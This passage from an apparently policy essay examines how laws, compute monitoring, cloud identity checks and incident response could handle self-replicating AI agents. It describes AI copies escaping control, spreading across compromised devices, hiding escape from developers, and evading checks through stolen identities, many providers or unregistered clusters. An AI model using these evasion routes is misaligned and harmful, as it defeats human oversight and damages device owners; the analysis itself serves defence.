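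The customs firm, its four hundred imitators and every hobbyist are therefore exempt from the heavier duties. An operator who runs ten thousand copies of somebody else's model is also exempt, since running a model does not count as training it. A thousand start-ups would together perform 10²⁶ training operations in about six weeks, with none of them coming near the threshold.

Starting from a large model does not appear to change this. The text of the RAISE Act on the New York State Senate's website counts compute for both fine-tuning and the original training, but it defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers.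 Similarly, under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute.

An earlier version of the RAISE Act would also have covered some distilled models. Lawmakers removed that part, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so developers can now use distillation to get some of a frontier model's ability without the legal duties that come with developing one.

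Over time the laws will apply to more models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But better software also reduces the computation needed to train an equally capable model. If training efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months, 15 months from now a developer will need only 10²⁵ operations to match a model that takes 10²⁶ today.

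The American definitions also fit replication poorly. Evading the control of a developer or user counts as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A system that did $1,000 of damage to each of a hundred thousand strangers would not meet that threshold, because the total would be $100 million. In New York and Illinois, developers must report the theft or escape of a frontier model's weights if it results in death or injury. Otherwise they must report it only if it leads to harm on the catastrophic scale just described, or if the model deceived the developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The rule on deception would probably cover a model that hid its escape, but not one that simply used a security gap somebody had left open. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial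 Intelligence Safety Measures Act* encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

California's legislators note in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation (text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, 2025).

Ordinary criminal law already applies to developers of every size. An American court convicted Robert Morris in 1990 for releasing a worm that he meant to enter other people's computers, although he had not meant it to bring them to a standstill. An operator whose agent broke into computers without instructions could argue that they never intended the break-in. If they had abandoned the agent a year earlier, prosecutors might also struggle to find them.

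### Watching the chips

Governments can track chips more easily than data or algorithms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: large training runs need buildings and power that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and people can count the operations that chips perform. An algorithm can be sent in an email, but a hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, which is hard to hide from a grid operator or a satellite.

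Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, so that they can bill them. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Chips that securely count their own operations would be more reliable. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years to get enough of them into use. Until then, regulators rely on developers to report their own training compute honestly.

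Decentralised training makes monitoring harder, because a developer can divide a run among many small sites. The strictest proposal considered in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home electric car charger.

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated what a determined developer would spend on hardware to pass each compute threshold using only unregistered clusters. The estimate is $1.6 million for 10²⁴ operations, the level above which that same proposal would ban training. It rises to $31 million for the European threshold and $3.8 billion for the American one. At the European threshold, spreading the hardware out would cost about three times as much as keeping it in one place.

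At these prices, secret training at the frontier would take the budget of a government or a very rich company. The start-up would have to save its whole budget for 26 years to afford even the $31 million. A thousand such start-ups could raise that sum by pooling ten days' spending, but they would have to organise themselves, and regulators would have trouble deciding which of them was the developer.

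The resulting model would also be worse than one trained efficiently with the same compute. In Rahman's simulation, a scattered run of 10²⁶ operations produces a model about as good as one from an efficient run with a fifth as many. The largest real run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used less than a hundredth of that compute, so the simulation extrapolates a long way. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures above 10²⁶ operations quite uncertain.

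Rahman recommends several countermeasures:

- **A register of chips that can prove where they are.** A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Many chips already in use cannot do this, however, and will not gain the ability later.
- **Rewards for whistleblowers.** Hundreds of sites need many workers, and any of them can talk. If each of a hundred workers has a 2% chance of reporting the operation, the chance that at least one does is 87%. The US securities regulator already pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects.
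- **A registration rule that counts memory as well as speed.** Owners would have to register any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. This would raise the cost of secretly passing the European threshold by about half.
- **Inspections at short notice.** The United States and Russia used to inspect each other's nuclear sites this way, and evidence from a single training site could expose the rest.

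Rahman also rejects slowing everybody's internet connection and monitoring traffic. Slower connections would be a huge burden on the public, and a developer with expensive chips could pay for a faster line. Monitoring would achieve little because the training data is encrypted and the sites need less bandwidth than many households use.

Even a perfect system for detecting training runs would miss most replicating systems, because running a copy takes far smaller machines than training a large model. The largest cluster exempt from registration under Rahman's rule could hold GLM-5.2 in compressed form, or 23 copies of Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself from Canada to India. The population that METR's researchers argued about, with 10,000 H100s, could be split among 625 such clusters. Television boxes would not appear in a register of AI chips. Control of compute could therefore prevent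 a population of copies from training a large successor, but would do little to stop the copies from running.

A register of who owns servers with good graphics processors could still help defenders know whom to warn, because replicators improve fastest if they capture those servers.

### Agreements between companies and governments

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed a red line under which no AI system should copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and take part. It is the broadest of the agreements and proposals, since it applies to hobbyists as well as OpenAI and covers both replication and automated AI development. But no authority enforces it, and Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. The customs firm approved a rule that the best-scoring version takes over, and whether that counts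 as approving each successor depends on how one interprets the red line. In the view of Bodkin and colleagues, people cannot meaningfully approve a change they do not understand, a standard that would rule out much of what the leading companies do now.

More recent proposals mostly cover a few large developers. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such tools would be most useful while a few data centres do most of the work. Amodei's plan of November 2026 is explicitly for frontier companies and includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testers, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger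 model to help build the next one.

The White House agreement is the narrowest. Reuters reported on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The commitments are voluntary, and of the six companies, only Meta and Nvidia are known mainly for publishing or supplying what small developers use.

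Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports on how much research is done by AI inside frontier companies and how fast their software improves. They also suggest limits on how much capabilities may grow in a given period, and procedures for pausing particular research jobs in data centres. They would apply the strictest reporting and auditing rules either to companies at the frontier or to any company whose systems pass some threshold of research ability. A threshold could eventually cover small developers who download a good enough open-weight model. Thousands of firms might then come under the rules within months of the first firm, and regulators would face the same shortage of auditors.

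Rules for a few companies still affect everybody else, because small developers get their best models and methods from large ones. If frontier companies slow down, the abilities that reach the customs firm a few months later will also arrive more slowly. A slowdown is less effective if makers of open-weight models keep going. Suppose they are four months behind and the leaders stop for 90 days. Their lag would shrink, but probably not to the one month it would reach if they kept up their pace, because they learn partly by copying new frontier models.

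David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The worry is reasonable, since large companies can pay for evaluators and withstand waiting periods more easily than their challengers. Exempting small developers reduces the burden on them, but the plan would then do almost nothing about the distributed scenario.

### Measures that do not require finding every developer

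**Securing devices** works no matter who released the replicator. Since April 2024, British law has banned easily guessed default passwords on connected household products. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to fix security flaws, normally for at least five years after a sale. Unbranded television boxes are the hardest case because their makers may ignore both laws. Customs officers and online shops would have to keep those boxes off the market.

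Replacing all two million devices in the Kimwolf botnet at $55 each would cost about $110 million, far less than the tens of billions of dollars in worm damage that GovAI's experts expected in a year with wide access to AI. But somebody would have to find the owners and persuade them to give up a box that still plays films. Businesses face higher costs. For example, a hospital may have to replace an old scanner because it cannot be updated, so a law that sets the same deadline for everybody would be hardest on such organisations.

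**Identity checks by cloud companies** would apply to the customs firm's abandoned agent when it tried to rent a machine abroad. A company would verify who owns the account, who runs it and what it is for, much as a bank does. Ansari considers such checks feasible in the near term. A 2023 executive order called for American cloud companies to verify foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

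Checks aimed at large training runs would miss AI systems that copy themselves, because running a copy takes far less computing power than training a model. Training with 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, while running a copy on one H100 for a month takes 720. To catch copies, cloud companies would have to check small accounts too, and periodically ask whether a person is still in charge. An agent could evade these checks by spreading its copies over many companies, using a stolen identity or paying somebody to answer for it. Each of these tactics gives defenders another chance to notice the agent, but a single large company that never asks would remove much of the benefit of the checks.

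The checks would also reduce privacy. A journalist or dissident may have good reasons to rent a server anonymously, and a database of customers' identities is a target for thieves. Ansari describes a less intrusive proposal in which cloud companies track only the chip-hours each customer uses, without looking at data or code. This protects trade secrets well but does not protect anonymity, and it is least useful for catching small copies.

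**Conditions on open-weight releases** would apply only to the few companies that train the best open-weight models. Governments could require those companies to test whether a model fine-tuned to stop refusing requests can replicate, and to give defenders access before publishing the weights. In New York and Illinois, publishing weights already counts as deployment, because the definition includes making a model available for copying and modification. A frontier developer must therefore publish a report about the model, but the report does not have to include a replication test.

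Two months of early access would give software makers a head start like the one Anthropic gave its partners with the Mythos models. The delay before public release would need to apply to nearly every leading model, since one developer that ignored it could supply everybody. Several of the best open-weight models come from China. Crowell & Moring note that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible in those states, but an American regulator would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American business.

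Researchers have the strongest objection to a waiting period. Universities use open weights to study how models work and to check companies' safety claims, and a model that only approved people may study is less open to criticism. Approved researchers could get the weights during the waiting period, but whoever chose them could exclude critics. A short, fixed delay followed by automatic publication would limit this power much better than a licence that officials can refuse. But it would be useless for a model that badly fails the replication test, because the model would still be published.

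**Incident response** matters most once copies are running. Cloud companies, internet providers and police forces in different countries would agree beforehand on whom to call, what evidence they need and who may shut down which machines. If copies double every four days and these organisations take 20 days to reach an agreement, they will face 32 times as many copies as on the first day. Exercises and emergency contacts cost little compared with such a delay. They also work against replicators made by criminals, who will not file safety plans.

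To respond effectively, governments may have to remove software from private machines. In April 2021 the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted malicious programs from hundreds of American computers that ran Microsoft's email server software, without asking the owners first. Defenders may have no faster method against a replicator on two million television boxes. But a government with a standing power to delete AI systems could use it against a political opponent's software, or against open-weight models that it dislikes. Chan and colleagues' concern that officials might slow every company except a favoured one also applies here. Requiring a court order for each operation and a public account afterwards would make abuse harder, but it would also take time. If the copies double every four days, a week's delay more than triples their number.
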